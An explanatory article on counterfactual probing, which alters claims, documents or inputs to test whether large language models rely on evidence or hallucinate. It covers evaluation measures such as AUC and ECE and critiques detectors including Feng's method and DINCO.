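# Counterfactual probing for detecting and reducing hallucinations in large language models

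## What is counterfactual probing, and which errors can it reveal?

Counterfactual probing tests a large language model for hallucinations, which are fluent outputs that are false or that the supplied evidence does not support. A tester asks the model a question, changes one thing in the input (a claim, a document, a word of the question or an image), then asks again and compares the two responses. The changed version is the counterfactual input. The model's sensitivity is how much its answer, probability or confidence changes between the original and counterfactual inputs. If an answer stays the same after the tester removes or reverses the evidence for it, the answer probably did not come from that evidence.

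*Counterfactual Probing for Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Feng, 2025) uses the name for one version of the test, which alters a claim that the model itself has made. The same comparison works with documents and images, and researchers have used it under several other names.

### Factuality and faithfulness

The definition of hallucination covers two kinds of error. A factuality error is a false statement, while a faithfulness error is a statement that the evidence given to the model doesn't support. A survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), *Large Language Models Hallucination*, gives examples of both. A model that names Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia makes a factuality error, since the capital is Riyadh. In the faithfulness example, a model is given a short passage about plastic pollution harming marine life and disrupting ocean ecosystems. When asked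 what harms plastic does, the model answers that it disrupts recycling in cities. That may well be true, but the passage doesn't support it.

An unfaithful answer can contradict its source or go beyond it. Alansari and Luqman call the first kind intrinsic and the second extrinsic. If the source says that Jane Austen wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, an answer that names Charles Dickens as the author contradicts it. An answer that names Austen and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797 goes beyond the source, though the addition could still be accurate. Their survey also counts logical errors and failures to follow instructions as unfaithful. Changing a document reveals little about either, so here faithfulness means only that the supplied evidence supports the answer.

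### Where an answer comes from

A language model can draw on two sources, parametric knowledge and context. Parametric knowledge is what the model can state from its training alone, and is named after the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Context is the documents or other evidence in the model's input. Many commercial products combine the two through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents and has the model answer from them. A shop's help chatbot often works this way. But the answer can look exactly the same whichever source the model drew on.

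Developers measure errors from the two sources separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a closed-book test, in which the model must answer "from its own knowledge", without web search or a knowledge base. Another measure covers what Anthropic calls input hallucination, where the model invents or materially misrepresents the contents of files, tool outputs or the user's earlier messages.

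How often frontier models hallucinate depends a good deal on how one counts. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* benchmark contains factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering, and Anthropic used its public questions for the closed-book test. The highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% of the questions correctly and about 12% wrongly, and it declines or answers only in part on the remaining 9% or so. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67. This is a large improvement on the scores slightly above 0 that Artificial Analysis (2025) reported for frontier models when the benchmark first appeared, even though the current version is harder for most models.

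The benchmark's own "hallucination rate" is instead the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. For Fable 5.2, this is about 12 in 21, or more than half. The lowest rate is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. A model that knows little can still have a low rate. The small model LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest, 8%, evidently because it declines most questions it cannot answer.

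Hallucination rates also depend on the choice of questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts a response as hallucinated if it contains any factual error, but its test uses conversations that users had already flagged for errors. OpenAI warns that rates on these conversations should be much higher than in ordinary use.

These figures count errors but don't show whether the model overlooked its evidence, misread it or never had any. A counterfactual test addresses part of that question.

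### The 30-day example

Suppose a shop's policy document says "Customers may return goods within 30 days." A customer asks the shop's chatbot how long they have, and the model answers 30 days. The answer matches the document, but 30 days is a common return period, so the model might well have given the same answer if it had ignored the document. We can't tell from the answer alone whether the model used the document.

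So the tester changes 30 to 45, leaves everything else alone and asks again.

If the model now answers 45, its answer depends on that sentence, since the number is very unlikely to have come from a general impression of how shops behave. This is good evidence only about the number. A model that answers "45 days, with a receipt" may have taken the 45 from the document and invented the receipt requirement.

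If the model still answers 30, the altered sentence did not determine the answer. The model most likely relied on parametric knowledge, giving the usual figure from the many return policies in its training data. Alternatively, it may have treated the 45 as a misprint, or the tester may have missed a second mention of 30 days, perhaps in a footer. In that last case, the answer does come from the document and the test is flawed.

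"I don't know" is the hardest response to interpret. The changed answer suggests that the edit had some effect, but the model has not followed the new evidence. It may have declined to answer because 45 conflicted with the number it would otherwise have given. It may also have declined by chance, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness and can respond differently to identical inputs. Asking several times with each version of the document helps to separate these cases. Either way, "I don't know" is a failure here because the document plainly states an answer. It would have been the correct response if the tester had deleted the sentence instead of changing the number.

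If the tester can see the model's probabilities, comparing them shows how much the answer depends on the document, even when the answer stays the same. Suppose the model gives the answer "30" a probability of 0.95 with the original document and 0.60 with the altered one. It answers 30 both times, but the drop of 0.35 shows that the document had some influence, though too little to change the answer.

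### The right reaction depends on the test

A good model changes its answer in the shop example, but it does not accept every alteration.

Counterfactual probing can also test parametric knowledge, with no document. One of Feng's examples changes the year in the claim "World War II ended in 1945" to 1944. A model that has learned the date should accept the first claim and reject the second. Feng describes genuine knowledge as robust to such alterations. In this example, the date the model has learned stays the same when the claim changes, so its confidence should be highly sensitive to the alteration and fall sharply between the true sentence and the false one. A model that is equally confident in both probably has not learned the date.

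When the false year appears in a document and the model is asked when the war ended, the correct answer depends on the instructions. If the task is to report what the document says, the model should answer 1944. If the user wants the truth, it should answer 1945 and preferably point out the discrepancy. Private facts, such as a shop's return period, avoid most of this difficulty because there is no good reason for a model answering a customer to use its general impressions instead of the shop's own policy.

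Some alterations should also leave the answer unchanged. If the tester changes the shop's telephone number and the answer moves from 30 days to 14, something is wrong, even though the model is sensitive to the document. A tester therefore has to decide on the right reaction before running the test, and much of the work is designing an alteration that has only one right reaction.

### Dependence, support and truth

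A test that changes a document measures dependence, which is whether the answer would have been different if the evidence had been different. Chatbot users mostly care whether the answers are correct. An answer can be dependent or independent, and correct or incorrect, and all four combinations occur. In the table, "correct" means true of the shop's actual policy.

| | Depends on the document | Independent of the document |
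|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | The document has the current period, 30 days. The model reads it and answers 30. | The document has the current period, 30 days. The model answers 30 because most shops allow 30. |
| **Incorrect** | The shop has cut the period to 14 days, but the old document still has 30. The model reads it and answers 30. | The document has the current period, 14 days. The model answers 30 because most shops allow 30. |

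A test of dependence flags both cases in the right-hand column: the model that answers 30 when the document says 14, and the model that answers 30 from habit and happens to be right. The second flag is a false alarm if only today's answer matters, but it is still useful because this model will keep answering 30 after the shop changes its policy, just as it did with the altered document.

The test misses the lower left-hand cell completely. A model that faithfully repeats an outdated document will do the same with an altered one, so it passes. Tests with altered claims have a similar limitation. A model that learned a wrong date in training may stick to it and reject every alternative, including the true date.

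How much this matters depends on how many answers fall in each cell. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 80 are dependent and correct, 6 are dependent and incorrect, 10 are independent and correct, and 4 are independent and incorrect. A flawless test of dependence would flag the 14 independent answers. Only 4 of those are wrong, and the test would miss 6 of the chatbot's 10 errors. If most of the errors were independent answers, the same test would catch most of them.

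A tester can find out whether a document supports an answer by comparing the two texts, regardless of how the model arrived at the answer. If a model answers 30 from habit and the document also contains 30, the answer is supported but does not depend on the document. An answer can also depend on the document without being supported by it. Suppose the document allows 30 days for clothing and 14 for electronics, and the model answers 30 to a customer with a broken radio. If the 30 in the document is changed to 45, the model answers 45. It is using the document but reading the wrong line, so the document supports neither answer. Dependence is evidence about where an answer came from, and a tester who wants to know whether the answer is supported or true has to check that directly.

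### Measuring a detector: AUC and ECE

To turn a test into a hallucination detector, researchers score each statement, giving higher scores to more suspicious ones. They then compare the scores with labels that mark which statements are hallucinations. A common summary of the detector's performance is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen hallucination above a randomly chosen sound statement, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

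For example, a detector might score two hallucinations at 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound statements at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a hallucination with a sound statement. The hallucination at 0.9 scores higher than all three sound statements, while the one at 0.4 scores higher than two of them but lower than the one at 0.6. The detector ranks five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half a correct pair.

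The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it at 0.83. This makes it convenient for comparing detectors whose scores run on different scales, but anyone using a detector must still choose a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, the detector above flags one hallucination and one sound statement and misses the other hallucination, which is less impressive than 0.83 might suggest. The AUC also depends on what the labels mean. If they mark false statements, a detector of unsupported statements may score poorly even if it identifies unsupported statements well.

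The other measure concerns confidence, which models sometimes overstate. Anthropic, for example, found a surprising number of cases in which its model Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so lower is better. To compute it, researchers group answers with similar confidence, measure the gap in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

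Suppose a model answers 20 questions. On 10 of them it states 90% confidence and gets 6 right, a gap of 0.30. On the other 10 it states 60% confidence and gets 5 right, a gap of 0.10. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20, which means the model's stated confidence differs from its accuracy by an average of 20 percentage points.

A good ECE does not guarantee a good AUC, or the reverse. For example, a model that states 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time has an ECE of zero. But its AUC is only 0.5, because its confidence is the same for every answer and so can't help identify the wrong ones.

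## How are altered inputs made, and what makes one a fair test?

Changing 30 days to 45 in the shop's return policy is a fair test only if the model was unlikely to guess 45, the document contained no other return period, and the edit had no side effects. Researchers have found several ways to meet these conditions, or at least to detect when they aren't met.

### What a tester can change

The altered part can be a claim, a document, a question or an image. Feng's change from 1945 to 1944 alters a claim, and the edit to the shop's policy alters a document. To alter a question, the tester could ask how long a customer has to return *opened* goods and check whether the model accounts for the new condition. To alter an image, the tester could change a red car in a photograph to blue and ask the model what colour the car is.

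The table shows the five common ways to alter an input, each applied to the shop's policy. The question is always how long a customer has to return goods.

| Alteration | Text in the altered document | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | The sentence about returns is gone. | The document gives no period. |
| Masking | "Customers may return goods within XX days." | The document gives no period. |
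| Replacement | "Customers may return goods within 45 days." | 45 days |
| Added contradiction | The original sentence, and later "Customers have 45 days to return goods." | The document gives two periods, 30 and 45 days. |
| Irrelevant noise | The original sentence, and later "The shop opens at nine on weekdays." | 30 days |

The same alterations work on other targets. For example, covering the car in the photograph is masking, and adding a tree to the background is irrelevant noise. Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *When Knowledge Changes*, use eleven kinds of alteration to test RAG systems, including typing errors, stray fragments of computer code and changes to the search settings. They also describe MetaRAG, a tool that alters statements from the finished answer instead of the documents, then checks whether the documents support the altered versions.

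A false number can replace the original or be added in a contradicting sentence, but only replacement leaves the document with a single answer. If the model still answers 30 when the document contains both numbers, it may have read both sentences and picked one, so the result is harder to interpret.

### Minimal edits

A minimal edit changes only as much of the input as it takes to change the right answer. Altering a single number in the returns policy leaves only one edit that could explain a new answer from the chatbot, whereas rewriting the whole policy leaves many.

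The smallest possible edit can leave a document contradicting itself. Suppose the policy continues with an example: "If you buy a coat on 1 March, you can return it until 31 March." If a tester changes 30 to 45 but leaves the example alone, the document supports both answers, and a model that still answers 30 may have worked it out from the dates. The tester also has to change 31 March to 15 April. In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) test models with questions about scientific papers. They edit one passage that determines the answer, then update every other mention that depends on it.

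Researchers altered inputs to train and test text classifiers before today's chatbots existed. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had people revise texts such as film reviews just enough to reverse the correct label, for instance from positive to negative. They then trained classifiers on the original and revised texts together, which they called counterfactually augmented data. Gardner and colleagues (2020) used similar handmade edits for testing. Each of their contrast sets groups a test item with close variants, most of which have a different right answer. A classifier that treats every review mentioning an award as positive may get the original right, but it will fail on a negative variant that still mentions the award.

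Researchers now often have language models write the edits. Kehelella and Dutta (2026), in *CoffeQA*, use GPT-4o-mini in three steps:

1. The model classifies the original answer as a person, location, organisation, date or number. Kehelella and Dutta exclude questions whose answers are of any other type.
2. It proposes a different answer of the same type. The prompt asks for one that is close to the original in scale, category or context.
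3. It rewrites the passage to support the new answer. The prompt tells it to replace the old answer and any words that depend on it grammatically, "keeping everything else in the passage exactly the same".

Kehelella and Dutta use the rewritten passages to train small models, but the same method can produce tests. However, it can't handle questions that ask for a reason or an explanation, and its instruction about grammar doesn't clearly cover the coat example, where the second date is calculated from the return period.

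Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Encode Once, Answer Many*, edit both documents in a pair. They choose a fact in a passage, such as a name, number or date, and make two copies of the passage, each with a different invented value. One copy of the shop's policy might allow 37 days and the other 52. The model answers the same question about each copy, and one of their measures is how often it gets both right. Because both values are invented, the model's memory favours neither, and any awkwardness from editing is likely to affect both copies about equally.

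### The closed-book filter

A right answer about an unedited document is weak evidence that the model used the document if it could have answered without it. Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024), in *RepLiQA*, found this problem in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with supporting documents from Wikipedia and the web. When they withheld the documents, the scores of the models they checked did not fall much, and at least one rose slightly. Deleting the evidence from such a document would often leave the answer unchanged, even if the model had used the document the first time.

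The closed-book filter removes these questions. It keeps only questions that the model gets wrong without the document and right with it, so the document must have contributed to the right answer.

One attempt per question is not enough. If a model has a 30% chance of guessing an answer without the document, a single closed-book attempt would let the question through 70% of the time. Requiring the model to fail ten times in a row reduces that to 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Kim and colleagues run the filter ten times and keep only questions that meet both conditions every time.

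The filter also changes what the test measures, since it discards the questions on which memory competes most strongly with the document. Zhong and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, passages with invented values, and it answered 93.8% of the questions correctly. When the passages instead contradicted well-known facts that the model had given correctly without any passage, it followed the passage 84.7% of the time and gave the well-known fact 11.9% of the time. These results suggest that a filtered test can overstate how reliably a model follows documents that contradict its memory. To study those conflicts, a tester needs to keep the questions that the model answers correctly without the document.

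### Fictional documents

Another way to prevent a model from answering from memory is to write documents about things that do not exist. RepLiQA contains 17,954 such documents, each about 1,000 words long and accompanied by five questions. Monteiro and colleagues commissioned writers to invent events, people and places, and the writers used tools such as random name generators to avoid references to real ones. One document describes a ransomware attack on "Greenfield University" on 15 October 2023.

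A model can't recall an invented event, but it may be able to guess the answer to a question about it. The question about Greenfield is which incident on that date drew attention to the role of insiders in cybersecurity breaches at educational institutions. "A ransomware attack" is a natural guess, so only the university's name in the answer is good evidence that the model used the document. Kim and colleagues sensibly apply the closed-book filter to RepLiQA as well.

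Fictional documents also stop being useful as tests once they enter training data. Monteiro and colleagues planned to delay this by publishing RepLiQA in five parts between June 2024 and June 2025. That schedule has ended, so newer models may have trained on all five parts.

Testers can avoid this by inventing new values for each test. When given no passage, Qwen3-4B-Instruct correctly answered 18.4% of a set of ordinary benchmark questions, but only 0.4% of the questions about Zhong and colleagues' paired documents.

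### Checking that the meaning changed

An edit can change the words without changing the answer. If the tester replaces "30 days" with "one month", a model that still answers 30 days has hardly made a mistake. Similarly, a language model asked for a false version of "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics" might write "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry". She won both, so a well-informed model will accept both claims, and a test that labels the second one false will count this as a failure to tell true from false. A usable alternative, or distractor, must be plausible and contradict the claim being tested. Distractors can also overlap, which is why some methods weight them.

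Xu and colleagues check that each edited paper supports only one answer, that no support for the original answer remains and that the edit has not changed unrelated text. They also review the test pairs by hand.

Kim and colleagues have a language model judge whether the evidence needed for the answer is still intact. They do not rely on the type of alteration alone, because its effect depends on how much of the text is altered. A few nonsense sentences do not change a document's meaning, but replacing 95% of the text with nonsense does. Two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs, and each agreed with the judge 93% to 95% of the time. Only 12 of these pairs involved a change of meaning, so the agreement is weak evidence that the judge can recognise a successful counterfactual edit.

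Kehelella and Dutta check their edits by running a model on them. They calculate

score = (loss with the passage ÷ loss without it) ÷ (match + δ)

Loss is higher when the model assigns the intended answer a lower probability. For a one-word answer, it is the negative logarithm of that probability. The match is the word overlap between the model's actual answer and the intended one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The small constant δ prevents division by zero. Lower scores are better, and Kehelella and Dutta accept scores up to 0.3 in their main experiments.

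Suppose the model gives the intended answer, so the match is 1, and the passage raises that answer's probability from 0.02 to 0.80. The loss falls from 3.91 to 0.22, and the score is about 0.06. If the probability was already 0.60 without the passage, the loss falls only from 0.51 to 0.22. The score is then about 0.44, and the edit fails the check because the model might well have given this answer anyway.

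Using a teacher model to check the edits works for training data, where the aim is to find passages that the model follows. In a test, a person or a different model has to check them. If the model being tested did the checking, the tester would discard an edit as faulty whenever the model didn't follow the document, and the remaining edits would make it look as if the model always does.

Measures of textual similarity are poor at distinguishing a real passage from an altered one that no longer supports the answer. In *InfoMem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model write two false versions of each passage, keeping its topic and style but removing its support for the answer. They used several scores to rank the real passage against the two false ones. Their measure is the average of 1 divided by the real passage's rank, so 1 is perfect and random ordering gives about 0.61. Three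 similarity scores reached only 0.71 to 0.73, while a score based on how much each passage raised the probability of the right answer reached 0.98. That last result is somewhat inflated because they kept only questions that the scoring model got wrong without the real passage and right with it.

### Control edits

Even a valid edit may change the answer for the wrong reason. To measure how often this happens, a tester can use a control edit, which resembles the real edit in length and style but should not affect the answer, like the earlier change to the shop's telephone number. Suppose the chatbot's answer changes in 40 of 100 trials after the real edit and in 35 of 100 after the control. Without the control, the tester would attribute all 40 changes to the altered return period, when most of them come from the chatbot's instability.

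Xu and colleagues therefore make several altered versions of each paper: an edit that changes the answer, a paraphrase with the same meaning, a version without the evidence, and a version with irrelevant text of matched length. On one set of questions, the small model Qwen3-4B-Base was right 49.0% of the time with the original papers, 48.7% with the paraphrases, and 44.5% with the papers edited to change the answer. Rewording alone made almost no difference, which makes it more likely that the drop on the edited papers came from the changed evidence.

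It also helps to check whether the model gives the new answer before the edit. If the chatbot sometimes answers 45 when the policy still has 30, a 45 after the edit is weaker evidence that it read the document. *RAG-Stress* (2026) includes this comparison for a Llama and a Qwen model, which almost never gave the planted answer with clean documents. In about 55% of all paired runs, the model gave the right answer with the clean document and the planted one with the edited document. This comparison controls only for guessing, and the paper notes that such counts do not establish that the edits were valid.

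### Side effects of removal and replacement

Removing a sentence takes away evidence, but it also shortens the input and moves everything after it. Either change can affect the answer. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, avoid this with one-sentence documents that contain the same number of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. For the capital of France, their examples are:

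- true: "The capital of France is Paris."
- counterfactual: "The capital of France is Tokyo."
- irrelevant: "The capital of Canada is Ottawa."
- neutral: "Snow melted slowly on the hills."

Replacing the true sentence with the neutral one removes the evidence and leaves every later token in the same position.

Matching prompt length can change an experiment's conclusion. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), a model solved mathematics problems less accurately after reading a set of proposed solutions. Solutions to unrelated problems, in a prompt of similar length, reproduced much of the loss, and the difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant. Without this control, the loss could have been attributed to errors in the proposed solutions. Length may not fully explain the loss, though. Of the 192 wrong answers in the control condition, 104 matched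 an answer to one of the unrelated problems, so the unrelated text probably supplied some of these errors. The control also had to exclude unrelated answers that happened to be correct for the target problem.

A tester can separate the effects of input length and evidence position by varying each independently. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) places the evidence at ten positions in inputs of four lengths, from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.

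In a RAG system, even moving text can change which evidence the model receives. These systems usually divide documents into chunks and fetch only those that best match the question. Kim and colleagues asked what obstacle a runner called Emily had faced in her marathon training, and the system correctly answered that she had a minor ankle sprain. They then moved the boundaries between chunks without changing any facts. The system fetched a different part of the document and answered that Emily had struggled to balance training with a full-time job. Deleting a sentence elsewhere could have caused the same shift, and a tester could have wrongly attributed the new answer to the loss of that sentence's content.

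Replacement keeps the length roughly constant but can produce strange text. A model that reads that the capital of France is Tokyo may reasonably suspect a mistake. In their main experiments, Afendulev and colleagues therefore tell the model to use a relevant document even when it conflicts with what the model knows. This makes the right answer clear, but the test then measures how well the model follows that instruction, and the model may behave differently without the instruction. A more plausible replacement, such as Lyon, would look less like a mistake, but a model that doesn't know the capital is also more likely to guess Lyon.

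## Can altered versions of a claim show whether the model knows it?

When a model answers from what it learned in training, there is no document to edit, so the tester alters the claim itself. The test requires no outside sources, but its reliability depends on how well the model judges its own claims.

### Feng's detector

Feng's detector splits a response into statements and uses prompt templates to write altered versions of each one. It makes four types of change.

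| Type | Original | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Einstein developed the theory of relativity. | Newton developed the theory of relativity. |
| Temporal | World War II ended in 1945. | World War II ended in 1944. |
| Quantitative | The human heart has four chambers. | The human heart has three chambers. |
| Logical | Rain causes wet streets. | Wet streets cause rain. |

The detector then obtains the model's confidence in the original statement and in each altered version, and averages the gaps:

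sensitivity = average of |confidence in the original − confidence in an altered version|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of each gap counts, not its direction. Suppose a model is 95% confident that the war ended in 1945, and 5%, 10%, 10% and 15% confident in four other years. The gaps are 0.90, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.80, so the sensitivity is 0.85. Feng takes high sensitivity as a sign of knowledge and low sensitivity as a possible sign of hallucination.

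*A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) describes inconsistent sensitivity, rather than low sensitivity, as the warning sign. An average can hide this inconsistency. For example, gaps of 0.90, 0.90, 0 and 0 have the same average as four gaps of 0.45. Feng's detector therefore also measures the variance of the confidences. It combines the variance and sensitivity into a hallucination probability, and flags statements above a threshold for more cautious rewriting. Feng describes the method of combining them only as a "learned or heuristic weighting scheme", which makes the detector hard to reproduce.

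### A small evaluation

Feng tested the detector on 200 short factual statements, 50 hallucinations from GPT-4, and 100 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the results below, precision is the share of flagged statements that are hallucinations, recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Simple confidence means asking the model how sure it is, and self-consistency means sampling several responses and measuring how well they agree.

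| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual probing | 0.833 | 0.800 | 0.816 |
| Self-consistency | 0.772 | 0.801 | 0.786 |
| Simple confidence | 0.695 | 0.748 | 0.721 |

Feng writes that counterfactual probing is better on all metrics, but its recall is slightly below that of self-consistency. Its advantage comes from raising fewer false alarms. Its confidence estimates are better calibrated than those of simple confidence, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.095 against 0.142. Feng gives no ECE for self-consistency.

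The lead in F1 is too small to mean much on so few statements. Feng reports an F1 of 0.816 on the TruthfulQA items, which are balanced between truthful and misleading answers. If 50 of the 100 are misleading, a recall of 0.80 means the detector caught 40 of them, and the margin of error on that recall is about 11 percentage points either way. The reported figures are also slightly inconsistent. A precision of 0.833 would mean 8 false alarms in addition to the 10 misses, which gives an accuracy of 82%, but the results table lists 85%. Feng also set the thresholds to maximise F1 on TruthfulQA, which may have inflated the detector's scores.

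Removing one type of alteration at a time suggests that the factual ones matter most. F1 falls from 0.816 to 0.774 without them, to 0.798 when Feng removes either the temporal or the logical ones, and to 0.804 without the quantitative ones. On 100 balanced items, one more missed hallucination would be enough to cause the drop to 0.804.

The test material is a more basic problem. The TruthfulQA answers came from the benchmark, but the detector is meant to catch a model's own errors. A model may easily reject false statements that someone else wrote, but it was inclined to produce its own errors. The 50 examples from GPT-4 are real model errors, but they are all hallucinations, so they can't show how often the detector raises a false alarm.

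### Why the direction of the gap matters

Suppose a response includes the false claim "The Berlin Wall fell in 1988", and the detector compares it with an altered version that has the true year, 1989. The table gives invented confidences for three models.

| What the model has learned | Confidence in 1988 | Confidence in 1989 | Absolute difference | Signed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right year | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.90 |
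| No particular year | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| The wrong year, 1988 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | +0.90 |

The claim is false, so a good detector would flag it in every row. Feng's sensitivity is low only for the model that has learned no particular year. The model that has learned the right year assigns very low confidence to 1988, but the absolute difference is 0.90, so the claim scores as known. The variance doesn't help, because it also doesn't show whether the model favors the claim or its altered versions.

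Keeping the sign solves this, because a detector that flags every claim the model doesn't clearly prefer to its alternatives would catch the error in the first two rows. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) makes a similar argument about words in a question, which can push a model towards the right answer or a wrong one: "absolute sensitivity would conflate these two roles."

The problem is milder with several altered versions. Suppose the detector compares 1988 with 1987, 1989, 1990 and 1991, and the model that has learned the right year gives every year except 1989 a confidence of 0.05. The average gap is only about 0.23. Feng's altered versions should all be false, which would exclude 1989. But altering a false claim can easily produce the true one, especially if the model that writes the alteration has learned the right answer.

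Models commonly make a claim and then reject it. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, collected ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions from the small model Qwen3-8B. The answer the model was most likely to generate was also the one it rated most likely to be correct on only 592 questions.

Feng's case studies are hard to reconcile with the method. The detector should flag claims with low sensitivity, but four flawed claims in the case studies have sensitivities from 0.64 to 0.72, which look high. The 1988 claim is one of them, at 0.68. Feng writes that the detector flagged another, "The Nile is the longest river at 7,000 km", for "minimal sensitivity", yet the table lists its sensitivity as 0.72.

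An alteration can also miss the error, as it does with the Nile claim. The altered version replaced the Nile with the Amazon, but Feng corrects the length, which should be about 6,650 km. A model could be sure that the Nile is longer than the Amazon and still have the length wrong.

### Suggestibility and DINCO

Wang and Stengel-Eskin's method, DINCO (Distractor-Normalized Coherence), starts from a different weakness in the model's confidence, which is suggestibility, the tendency to become more confident in a claim because it is in the prompt. Their example is the South Korean actor Kang Ji-hwan. A model that has learned little about him might be 60% confident that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% confident that he was born in 1990. He can't have been born in both years, so the two probabilities should total at most 100%, but they total 120%.

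DINCO corrects for this by dividing the confidence in a claim by the total confidence in the claim and its distractors. With the two birth years, the result is 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.60) = 0.50. If the model is also 60% confident in 1985, the result falls to 0.60 ÷ 1.80, or about 0.33.

The division relies on the assumptions that suggestibility inflates the model's confidence in related claims by roughly the same factor, and that without this inflation the confidences in all the possible answers would add up to 1. The total is then an estimate of that factor, which is 1.2 for the two birth years.

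Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested whether a model is more suggestible when it doesn't know the answer. They added up Qwen3-8B's confidence in ten answers to each of 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The total was higher on average for questions the model had answered wrongly, but some of those had totals near 0, and many questions it had answered correctly had totals above 1. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

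The model has to judge each claim in a separate prompt. If one prompt listed all the candidates, the model could use arithmetic to make the percentages add up to 100, which would hide the inconsistency DINCO measures.

DINCO also never divides by less than 1. Suppose a model is 30% confident in its answer and 10% confident in the only distractor. Dividing by their sum, 0.40, would raise its confidence in the answer to 75% just because the distractor was poor. Dividing by 1 instead leaves it at 30%.

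### Weighting the distractors

The model writes its own distractors, usually through beam search, a procedure that collects several high-probability answers. Some of these will overlap, and if two mean the same thing, the total counts one alternative twice. A distractor that is compatible with the original claim shouldn't count at all. DINCO therefore multiplies the confidence in each distractor by two weights, both from a small natural language inference model, which estimates whether one sentence implies or contradicts another.

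- The uniqueness weight is 1 divided by the sum of the probabilities that each distractor, including this one, implies it. Two distractors with the same meaning get about 0.5 each.
- The contradiction weight is the probability that the distractor and the original claim contradict each other, averaged over both orders of the two sentences.

One TriviaQA question asks what a character in the film *The Living Daylights* kept in her cello case. Qwen3-8B answered "a gun" with a confidence of 1.00. The table shows four of the nine distractors.

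| Distractor | Confidence | Uniqueness | Contradiction | Added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bomb | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A jar of pickles | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| A jar of pickled gherkins | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| A secret weapon | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The two jars together count as about one alternative. The secret weapon hardly counts, because a gun could be one. With all nine distractors, the total is 5.91, and the model's confidence in "a gun" falls from 1.00 to 0.17. The model is equally sure of "a bomb", so it evidently doesn't know the answer. But the reference answer is "a machine gun", so DINCO lowered the model's confidence in a good guess, as it does with bad ones.

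In tests with Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, dividing the confidence helped only when the weights were used. The weighted version had an ECE of 0.171 and an AUC of 0.853, compared with 0.240 and 0.817 for the model's original confidence. Without the weights, division made both measures worse than the original, at 0.358 and 0.778.

### How well DINCO works

The final DINCO score is the average of the divided confidence and self-consistency, which here means the share of sampled answers that match the original. Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested it on TriviaQA, without its documents, and on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for frontier models. They also tested it on FactScore, which splits model-written biographies into separate claims and checks them against Wikipedia. Each cell below gives the ECE, then the AUC.

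| Test | Model | Original confidence | Self-consistency | DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-8B | 0.240 / 0.817 | 0.236 / 0.785 | 0.097 / 0.879 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1 | 0.547 / 0.644 | 0.220 / 0.750 | 0.089 / 0.786 |
| FactScore | Qwen3-8B | 0.433 / 0.625 | 0.162 / 0.771 | 0.076 / 0.767 |

Calibration improves greatly in all three rows, but the improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones is less consistent. On FactScore, DINCO's AUC is no better than self-consistency's. On SimpleQA, the probability that GPT-4.1 assigned to the words of its own answer gave an AUC of 0.800, slightly higher than DINCO's, but a much worse ECE of 0.263. Outside TriviaQA, then, DINCO mainly makes the confidence figures more realistic.

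These results are for a limit of ten calls to the model, which DINCO split equally between sampled answers and distractors. Self-consistency could not match DINCO on TriviaQA even with 100 samples. DINCO's calls take somewhat more computation, because the model has to judge each distractor as well as write it. With Qwen3-8B, DINCO used 32% more computation than self-consistency with ten samples, but self-consistency with 100 samples used 7.6 times as much as DINCO.

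### Testing without token probabilities

Most of these tests had the model judge an answer, then calculated confidence as the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Many commercial models don't provide these probabilities, so the tester has to ask the model for a list of candidate answers and a percentage for each.

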